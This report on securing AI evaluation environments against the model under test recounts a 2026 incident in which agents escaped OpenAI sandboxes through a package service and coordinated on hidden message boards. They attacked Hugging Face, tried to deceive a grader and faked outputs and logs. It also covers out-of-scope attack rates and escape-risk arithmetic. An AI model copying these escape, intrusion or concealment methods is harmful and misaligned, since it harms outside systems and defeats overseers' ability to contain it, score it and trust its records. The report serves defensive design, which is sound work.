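# Treating the evaluated AI model as an adversary when securing evaluation infrastructure

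## Evaluation environments and the assumption of an adversarial model

AI developers test their models' abilities before release, and some tests cover dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and independent groups run similar tests. In many of these tests, the model gets a command line and works through a long series of steps on its own, so the testers put it in an isolated computing environment where its actions should not harm anyone else.

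In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reached roughly the same conclusion, that an evaluation environment has to hold up even when the model under test tries to escape. Engineers who design for that case then check the design with red teams, which are people or AI agents authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most of the tools come from ordinary computer security, but the attacker's position is unusual because the testers deliberately put it inside the environment and need it to perform at its best.

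### From task to score

*ExploitGym* (2026) is a benchmark that measures whether an AI model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. The evaluated model receives the program's source code, build instructions and, if the testers choose, information about the weakness. It must then break into a copy of the program running on a separate remote target and capture a flag, a secret string that an ordinary user could not read.

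A language model only produces text, so another program, the harness, has to act on what it writes. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. When the model's reply contains a command, the harness passes it to the sandbox, the isolated environment where commands run, then collects the output and sends it back to the model, which replies with the next command. A model that acts through tools over many steps is called an agent. In ExploitGym, the agent can attack the target repeatedly and ask for a clean copy of it. When the attempt is graded at the end, it counts only if the agent captured the flag and a judge, itself an AI agent, approves the run. The judge receives the complete record and every file the agent produced.

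In Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for evaluations, the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. According to AISI's manual page *Sandboxing*, even a tool's code runs in the harness's own process, and only the work that the tool explicitly requests from the sandbox runs inside it. The evaluation group METR divides its own software the same way. METR's *Isolation Levels* also warns users that the sandbox's network rules do not govern tools, such as web search, that run on the model provider's machines.

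Most sandboxes are containers, which are isolated sets of processes that normally share the host machine's kernel. Whoever controls the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls everything that runs on it, so some evaluators add a hardened runtime between the container and the kernel. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a related benchmark built with Inspect, uses four containers per task. The agent works in two of them, a third holds the vulnerable program and a random secret, and the fourth runs a proxy and is the only one connected to the outside. *ExploitBench* (2026) runs a separate program outside the evaluation container to drive each run, but keeps the grader inside it. This is riskier because an agent that gained full control of the container might also gain control of its own grade.

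### Why the safeguards come off

Commercial models usually come with classifiers that screen traffic to and from the model and block requests for things like malware. A capability test run with these classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers. OpenAI says in its August 2026 report on an incident in its own evaluations that it runs ExploitGym without the production classifiers to estimate the model's maximum ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar reason for supplying outside evaluators with models that have reduced cyber safeguards. AISI also gave agents open internet access in its cyber tests, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it too.

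The drawback is that the test conditions bring out behaviour that customers would rarely meet. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). The exact factor deserves little weight because it is one company's measurement on one benchmark, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

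Anthropic adds that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, at least one breakout attempt can become likely even if attempts are rare. If one run in a thousand included a serious attempt to break out, and the runs were independent, a series of 5,000 runs would include at least one attempt with probability 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%.

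### The rule

The adversary assumption is a design rule that the controls on an evaluation environment must hold even if the evaluated model tries to defeat them. "Tries" refers to the model's conduct, meaning the commands it issues and the messages it sends. Following the rule does not require believing that the model has hostile motives or that an attempt is likely. The rule's worst-case reasoning comes from AI control research, which studies safety measures meant to work even if a model deliberately acts against them.

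*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) distinguishes inner protections, the constraints that alignment training puts on an agent's behaviour, from outer protections, which the environment's architecture imposes. It criticises current benchmarks for relying almost entirely on inner protections. If the designer assumes the model is an adversary, only outer protections count towards containment. An instruction in the prompt to stay off the internet is still worth writing, and Anthropic asks its partners to include one, but the designer has to plan for the model ignoring it.

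AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends that evaluations assume a capable model may act beyond its remit, and that containment not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. AISI came to this view after agents in its own tests took unauthorised actions. OpenAI goes further, telling designers to assume that models may find and exploit new vulnerabilities, gain privileges and attack the security controls themselves.

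The rule applies even to small details such as the wording of refusal messages. When METR's software refuses a request for the provider's web search, the message omits the name of the setting that would permit the search, because the caller may be the model under test.

A test of hacking ability also needs an environment more secure than the target inside it, as *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* points out. If the target is harder to break into than the environment is to break out of, any model that can pass the test can escape, and escaping may be the easier way to pass.

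### Accidents, untrusted code and agents that search

Evaluators did not initially treat the model as an adversary. AISI's August 2025 post *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes accidental damage to infrastructure by agents as the "primary current concern". Its topics for future research include defences against misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) that might attack their sandboxes, and the risk that an agent might reach from the sandbox into Inspect's own code.

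The toolkit's aims fit that ranking, in which a hostile model was a concern but not the one that worried people most. AISI wanted evaluators to match the isolation to the test along three axes: which tools the model gets, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. It released plugins for simple containers, for clusters of containers and, for high-risk tests, for full virtual machines. AISI was aware that a model might escape, since it was already running tests to measure whether agents could. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox software, cites AISI's guidance from that month for a threat model with an "actively hostile guest" and no egress (no network traffic leaving the environment).

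Simple barriers work well against accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong directory or fills a disk by mistake does not look for a way around a permission error. Resource limits, a disposable filesystem and separation from production systems contain most accidental damage.

Concern about untrusted code predates concern about adversarial models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how OpenAI tested models by running the programs they wrote. The intent behind public code is unknown, and generated code is often wrong, so OpenAI ran the programs in a sandbox meant to stop them from altering the host, persisting on it, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. Such code may well be malicious, but a person or model finished writing it before it ran.

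Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, turned this view into a test suite. They wrote 51 checks by hand in Python, each standing for one thing that malicious code might do:

- 19 look for information about the system, its directories and its files.
- 17 concern changes to the filesystem or its permissions.
- 8 concern contact with the outside, from a simple ping to an upload to cloud storage.
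- 7 concern dangerous operations, such as gaining administrator rights or shutting the machine down.

The researchers then ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code as an ordinary user on a hardened runtime and blocks nearly all network traffic. In the tests, it denied every outside connection and every dangerous operation, but it exposed environment variables containing keys and IP addresses, which led the researchers to review its configuration. On a research laptop, all the outside connections succeeded, as did the forced restart and shutdown. Some of the "denied" results on Dyff are inferences, because the researchers tested the riskier operations indirectly, for example by checking whether the account had permission to write to a file without writing to it.

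A suite like this catches a sandbox that somebody has left open, and many researchers would find problems by running it. It does not measure what a persistent attacker could do, because each check makes one attempt and stops. Rabin and colleagues also had three small Code Llama models write the checks, and only about 16% of the raw output was valid Python. Current agents, by contrast, read the error message, change the plan and try again. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) starts from this third threat model, in which the attacker already runs commands inside the sandbox and the only open question is whether it can get out.

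An attacker of this kind can combine small leaks of information. In one experiment, AISI instructed an agent to explore a sandbox whose only external network access was through proxies to language models. AISI reports that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and a timeline of the institute's research. Some of the clues were just domain names in network settings and certificates. Rabin and colleagues had judged that the system information visible inside Dyff would be of little help in an escape, since it generally concerned only the container. That may be right about Dyff, but AISI's result is a good reason to assess such items together rather than one at a time.

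### What there is to protect

The first concern is systems that belong to other people. In the AISI tests of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and some of it targeted real people. No agent broke out of the sandbox, but AISI had permitted internet access, so securing the host did not protect the people agents could reach online.

The evaluated model can also reach the tester's own infrastructure: the machines that host the sandboxes, the internal services they share, and the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that open other systems. Also in July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could have fixed it, and attacked OpenAI's research systems and the AI platform Hugging Face.

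A security failure can also invalidate the evaluation's score, which is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* describes a hypothetical agent that finds the host's container-management interface exposed, uses it to read the answers from the host's disk, and returns the right answer to every challenge without analysing any of them. The developer would record an excellent result but learn nothing about the ability it set out to measure. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a taxonomy of threats, lists misleading scores and invalid evidence as harms, alongside data exposure and unsafe actions.

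The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its own evaluation records that agents had cheated, and it changed its practice. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (published in late 2025) suggests keeping agents away from files that the scoring uses and deleting leftover material that reveals solutions. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software packages and reach destinations on an allowlist. CAISI acknowledges that tighter restrictions have a drawback, since a test that blocks legitimate methods will understate what the model could do in the world. Measures that improve security here mostly make measurement more accurate too, but restricting internet access can make it less accurate.

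### Whether "adversary" is the right word

One can object that the word "adversary" implies a malice nobody has shown, since the agent may only be pursuing its task. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that the agents were doing just that. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to solve the challenge, and it could not say how far they understood that they were acting in the real world. OpenAI likewise calls its models' actions a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluation. Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis of its own incidents is motivated reasoning and recklessness, neither of which amounts to a plan against the testers.

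The designer has to build the same controls whether an agent is malicious or only pursuing a high score, because a firewall treats a command the same way whatever the motive behind it. If an answer key on another machine would raise the score, an agent pursuing the score has a reason to reach that machine, and the controls have to stop the same commands that a malicious agent would send. An agent devoted to its task may also hide what it does. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, for example by injecting code into the evaluator's container, to hide that they had obtained a flag by cheating.

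Designers also cannot count on knowing a model's disposition in advance. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its incidents did.

Motive does matter for other questions, such as how often attempts will occur, what training might reduce them, and how far to trust a model that behaved well in a test it may have recognised. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin, 2026) addresses the last question by comparing agents with malware that detects when an analyst is watching. The paper advises evaluators to treat probing of the environment as a risk signal, which is sensible whether the agent is looking for a flag or something else.

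## How models under test broke out of OpenAI's evaluation environment

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their sandboxes through a package service that OpenAI had given them. Agents often need extra software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of the commercial product JFrog Artifactory. It fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the sandboxes, which had no direct internet connection.

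OpenAI's technical report describes an environment in which each run had its own container and separate controls governed the network. Some workloads could also reach web content through a central cache. Between May and July, agents got past all four barriers to leaving this environment: the host boundary (the container and the virtual machine around it), network rules, shared services, and the permissions attached to their credentials.

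### From the first attempts to the July repairs

Agents first tried to break out during training, on tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to make the package service fetch the documents. The network boundary blocked the request, but the attempt left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and began to write their own.

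This message board required no hacking, because OpenAI had issued the same package-service credential to many workloads, and that credential let agents write things that other agents could read. This failure of permissions also broke the separation between runs. By May 26, agents had used information from the board to turn the package service into a relay to the internet. The network rules still blocked direct connections from the sandbox, but the package service had a route out.

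On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed on the web. They used the tokens to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web cache, but the cache also carried requests that changed outside systems. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode contributed to the July intrusion.

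Agents began compromising the package service itself on June 26, during an ExploitGym evaluation. They used a flaw in how the service renewed credentials to turn their ordinary access into administrator rights. They created administrator accounts and installed plugins that ran their commands on the service. OpenAI did not stop the run after an alert on June 27. Late on July 4, heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable, and engineers investigating the outage found the takeover.

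Over July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could send. The boundary held at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. But the repairs addressed an administrator takeover, and the response leaders did not yet know that agents were using the service to communicate with one another. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

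### From the renewed escape to discovery

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service. Later that day, they set up a new message board, this time writing their messages as folder names. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that agents could post these messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As the investigators understand it, the product was not designed to keep its users from communicating.

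The rebuild had erased the old messages but not what a model had learned. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board ran on an internal research model it had trained while the earlier board and its route to the internet were open.

On July 9, two agents independently broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines the containers ran on. OpenAI's account of that day does not report either agent reaching the physical host. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. Outbound network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent got out through the package service instead. Attempts that day to regain administrator rights over the service failed, and this permission boundary held until July 13.

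The agents then gained a base outside OpenAI by taking over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. They got in through an application that required no login. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not breached. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began on July 11. The software that processes uploaded datasets was the first boundary to fail, disclosing internal credentials and later running the agents' commands. Agents executed code on 41 production workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Some permissions still limited the agents. One running GPT-5.6 Sol took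 over a worker, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and secrets.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or the related benchmark CyberGym. Activity fell on July 12, when many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. That day, agents used another zero-day to run code on OpenAI's package service and steal the key that signs its credentials.

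Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity by the package service's accounts led OpenAI to a new break-in on its own systems. Agents had used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from the package service's container to the host machine. In a separate run, agents based on another internal model found key material left over from the earlier attack and made themselves administrators again. They then took control of a cluster, and agents read 956 stored secrets that day. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response.

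### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were ones that no model had ever answered correctly. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the 898 in ExploitGym, or 22%. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible rather than just hard. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the weakness that the agent has to use. The agent that founded the main message board worked for seven hours before concluding that its assigned bug could never reveal the flag. The 30–40% estimate is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because agents sometimes captured the flag by another route when the task was impossible as written.

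OpenAI gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets could work longer, which made them more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the board.

Training had also rewarded this sort of search. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the timestamp, and the training process scored this as a success. OpenAI found that the model that drove the July attack did increasingly more of this out-of-bounds probing during part of its training.

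The agents' beliefs about the scoring then gave them a reason to go further. Within hours of founding the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the answer to any task. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and expected its judge to reject flags obtained this way, so they spent days trying to deceive that judge. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented the check, and the agents could have received full marks by simply submitting their flags.

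Even a working judge might not have discouraged the agents from cheating, because an agent with an impossible task had nothing to lose by it. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined the scoring and found that admitting failure earned the same failing grade as getting caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*.

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were classified as mainly trying to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators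 did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they regard the two goals as hard to separate. If the classifications are even roughly right, hiding the answer keys better would not have been enough, because agents were also trying to get details of the scoring.

Testers could require a working reference solution for each task before running it. That would remove many impossible tasks and probably many escape attempts. But hard tasks would remain, and an agent that has failed for hours may not be able to tell them from impossible ones.

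### A crowd of agents instead of one intruder

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that used the main message board between July 8 and 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

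These figures come from three investigators who spent six days on site and looked almost entirely at the week from July 7. Their inquiry did not cover the earlier training incidents, the July 19 break-in or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The count of 1,200 is probably more reliable than the count of 700, because a simple text search for the board's address matched 1,196 transcripts, while the count of 700 also depends on deciding what counts as taking part.

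Teams of human attackers don't work at this scale or speed. On July 11, a Hugging Face server's credentials appeared on the agents' board just 26 minutes after the server first disclosed its internal configuration. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, recalled in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that his security team saw a large number of simultaneous attempts, some clumsy. The team soon realized from the parallel activity that this was not an ordinary human attack.

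Agents' findings also remained available to other agents after the runs that produced them ended. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed the work of hundreds of others. The July 19 agents picked up key material from runs that were already over. Ending a run therefore does not stop other agents from using what its agent learned. Responders also have to clear any storage other agents can read and replace every credential the run may have touched.

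Some agents gave up their own chance of success by running risky experiments on their own targets or containers so that others could learn from the results, and a number of them crashed. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, preferably ones with little budget left. A defender who assumes that an intruder will protect its own position would not expect this behavior.

Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, pointed out that an AI attacker does not take breaks or sleep as a human does. Many runs lasted for days, and an agent could be far more dangerous at the end of a run than at the start because it might have gained new tools and stolen credentials. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois faults OpenAI for assessing risk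 only once, at the beginning. He therefore argues that each new capability an agent gains during a run should prompt a new decision about its tools and whether the run should continue.

In other ways the agents were poor intruders. They crashed the service they depended on and set off an alert by scanning the network. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, although agents often worked around automated security checks. The agents also tampered with their records, mainly to fool the scorer, and even faked the output of their own commands. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked output, and all the cases the investigators noticed were small tests. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the forged entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators,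 unless the graders and monitors use different records. Either way, testers need a record of each run that the agent cannot alter, even after it takes over its own container.

In July 2026, the agents chose to attack Hugging Face without being told to, even though their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in one target. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, contrasts this with two earlier cases. Human operators directed Anthropic's Claude in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox after a simulated user told it to.

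The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally acted on their scruples. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

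### Was the sandbox badly built?

Several security experts thought the incident revealed more about OpenAI's engineering than about its models. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought OpenAI should have found a way to air-gap the tests (physically disconnect them from other networks). Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy with their evals".

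Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI made the most specific criticism, in the tech publication The Stack. He called the agents' access to a package proxy entirely unnecessary. In his design, the agent requests a package from an outside person or another agent, who places it in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests commonly run behind a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction.

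OpenAI's first account emphasised how difficult the escape was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute" and exploited a zero-day in third-party software. The full August report adds that the environment combined several controls, and that the agents got past them through unknown flaws, indirect network paths and unexpected coordination.

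The critics were reacting to that short first account, and Saxe said he did not know the details of the setup. The August report supports OpenAI's account of the zero-days. The agents found at least three unknown flaws in one widely used product, and patching could not have closed them in advance. The direct network block also worked when an agent tested it. A poor sandbox at OpenAI cannot explain why the agents then got through the production defences of Hugging Face, a separate company.

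But the same report contains much evidence for the critics. Many workloads shared one credential for a service that agents could write to and that could reach the internet. The kernel flaw of July 19 was already public. The stolen key material was in a cache that anyone on the network could read. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in May, but agents could still reach the same kind of service when the evaluations resumed in July.

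OpenAI also knew of a better way to isolate workloads. According to The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued in a public talk on July 1 that microVMs protect a host better than containers do, and warned that an overzealous model might attack the kernel. OpenAI did not require microVMs for all workloads in this research environment until July 20. However, stronger sandboxes alone would not have closed the route to the internet, because it ran through a service the agents were allowed to use.

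The agents used zero-days to get through the package service. This was enough to reach the internet because the network was designed so that its rules protected the sandbox only as long as the service behaved as intended. On balance, the critics' view of the architecture is right, as is OpenAI's view of the attacker. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging inadequate safeguards and more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested these claims.

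A designer who accepts the critics' view would first remove paths the agents could use. If the package store had been read-only and had no connection to the internet, the agents could not have used it to reach the internet or leave each other messages. An air gap alone would have protected Hugging Face, but agents could still have used a writable service inside it to share discoveries and attack OpenAI's own machines. Removing paths also has a drawback, because OpenAI had opened some of them for workloads that needed browsing or package downloads.

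A designer who takes the zero-days seriously has to assume that the agent will compromise any remaining service, and that something independent of the service must then stop it. For a package service, this means a firewall that the service cannot reconfigure, credentials that work for only one run, and an alarm outside the agent's reach. OpenAI's later changes draw on both views, since the company removed the package service and began adding separate layers of network control. The California complaint alleges that an agent escaped again on September 20 and reached an outside chatbot, after OpenAI had introduced what the company called security hardening.

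## How capable an attacker the environment must withstand

Removing paths and adding independent barriers cost money and can make a test less realistic, so designers have to decide how strong an attacker to build for. The threat level is the capability, effort and access of the attacker that an environment should withstand. Defenders have to guess most of this for a human intruder, but testers set much of it for an evaluated model because they decide which safeguards to switch off, how long each run may last and how many runs to launch. They cannot set how well the model hacks or how readily it leaves its task, and the test is often meant to find that out.

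### What makes up the threat level

Some of the most direct public evidence of AI hacking skill comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. In May 2026, one model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately built an attack path into it.

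AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. An agent starts without login details and has to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research part of the network. AISI published the results on December 1. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two newer models completed 23 runs in total, by the counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

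AISI attached many caveats to this result. The range had automated defences but no security team, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work to reach. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

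Some of those caveats matter less for an evaluation environment than for a company. An evaluated model always starts inside, with a command line, so the head start that the router gave the Astra models is close to what it normally has. A security team may not be watching either, or may not recognise what it sees, as OpenAI's response in June showed. But Zero Energy is a Windows office network, while most sandboxes are containers on shared machines. The result is good evidence of skill, but it does not give the probability that the same model would escape a particular sandbox.

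Developers also publish their own ratings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can reach the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's safety framework by finding and exploiting zero-days across hardened systems on its own. OpenAI puts both Astra models at that level. Anyone who tests such a model can hardly assume that it won't find unknown flaws in the sandbox.

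How dangerous that skill is during a test depends on which safeguards are off. OpenAI's customers get the classifiers, a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky tool calls. A test of maximum skill has to drop the classifiers, because OpenAI found that they would have flagged the ExploitGym work, but it may not have to drop the other safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it checked. A reviewing model given the scope of the exercise could let the agent attack its target and block attacks on anything else.

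A model's tendency to leave its scope varies separately from its skill. AISI measured this tendency in simulations where an agent could attack open-source software outside its task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

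These rates come from a simulation that the model may have recognised, and AISI regards this as the main limitation. AISI also used earlier incidents to design its method, so the simulation may bring out more bad behaviour than an ordinary test would. The rate in AISI's July tests on the live internet was lower but still high, at about 8% of runs, even though the prompt named several systems as out of scope. OpenAI says that two of the 19 separate events AISI identified in those runs came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

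More tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, give an agent more time to look for weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that success in container escape tests rose with the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours. AISI's standard measure of cyber skill allows 2.5 million tokens per task, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. A model's score on that measure is therefore weak evidence of what it can do in a run that uses 29 times as many tokens.

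An attacker who knows the environment can skip much of the search for weaknesses. Some models in the container-escape tests did better when the researchers hinted at the weakness. An agent can also gather this knowledge itself. OpenAI's agents found the kernel flaw they used on July 19 by identifying the kernel version of the machine they were running on. If an environment's design or source code is public, it probably has to withstand a model that has read about it in training.

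An agent can get knowledge and tools from other agents, including agents from runs that ended long ago. In its July 20 cleanup, OpenAI disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Earlier that month, an agent had planted its own version of a trusted benchmark image in the package service's cache. Any later run that fetched the image would have executed the agent's code, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did.

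Leftovers like these make it risky to base the threat level only on the model under test, since a different model may have left them, as with the key material of July 19. If a weak model shares or inherits a stronger model's storage, the environment has to withstand the weak model with whatever the stronger one found.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Let p be the probability that a single run escapes. A run fails to escape with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

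1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.0001, or one run in ten thousand, this comes to about 9.5% for 1,000 runs and 63% for 10,000.

| Chance of escape per run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The environment may realistically face a large number of agents. OpenAI has run tens of thousands, and training runs add to the total if they use the same infrastructure. Price does little to limit this number, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.

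If a developer accepts a 1% chance of an escape over 10,000 runs, the chance of an escape per run, p, can be no higher than about one in a million. p is the chance that an agent seriously tries to escape times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If agents tried as often as Astra attacked outside software in AISI's simulation, no more than about one attempt in 290,000 could succeed. If only one run in a thousand included an attempt, the sandbox could let through one attempt in a thousand and still meet the target.

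In theory, the sandbox can therefore be weaker if the model is less reckless or a prompt keeps it in scope. But the designer would be relying on an attempt rate measured under other conditions, perhaps on an earlier version of the model. Treating the model as an adversary means assuming that an attempt is certain and asking whether the sandbox still holds.

The formula also treats every run as equally dangerous. If the chance of escape grew in proportion to the tokens spent, a run of 73 million tokens would count as about 29 runs of 2.5 million. It may count as more, because agents can gather tools and credentials as they go.

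Shared findings are a more serious problem for the formula, which assumes that a failed run doesn't change the next run's chances. Agents that fail to escape can still leave something useful behind, such as the address of a service or half of an exploit. If an agent posts a partial finding halfway through 1,000 runs with p = 0.0001, and that finding raises the chance to 1% for every later run, the chance of at least one escape rises from 9.5% to about 99.4%. These numbers are invented, but the findings that OpenAI's agents shared in May had a similar effect.

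Runs can also depend on one another without exchanging messages, because they use the same model and software, so a flaw that one agent can find is open to all of them. If there is a 10% chance that the environment contains a flaw that each run finds with probability 0.001, and a 90% chance that it contains none, the average risk per run is still 0.0001. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of any escape is about 10%, well below the 63% that the formula gives, but if the flaw exists, about ten runs escape. Such an environment can look safe through many evaluations and then fail repeatedly once a model learns to find the flaw.

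Separating the runs, with fresh storage and no shared place to write, brings the situation closer to the simple formula but does not remove the common flaw. The threat level should therefore include the number of runs from the beginning, and a team that approves an environment for 100 runs should review it again before anyone launches 100,000.

### Securing the environment before the capability is known

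A model's capability is uncertain until someone tests it, and the test needs an environment that is already secure enough. AISI wrote in 2025 that testers find it hard to predict how proficient a model will be or whether it will pursue misaligned goals. Prediction is harder during training, because the model changes while it is using the environment. For instance, an early check on OpenAI's internal research model would have missed much of the probing the model learned later.

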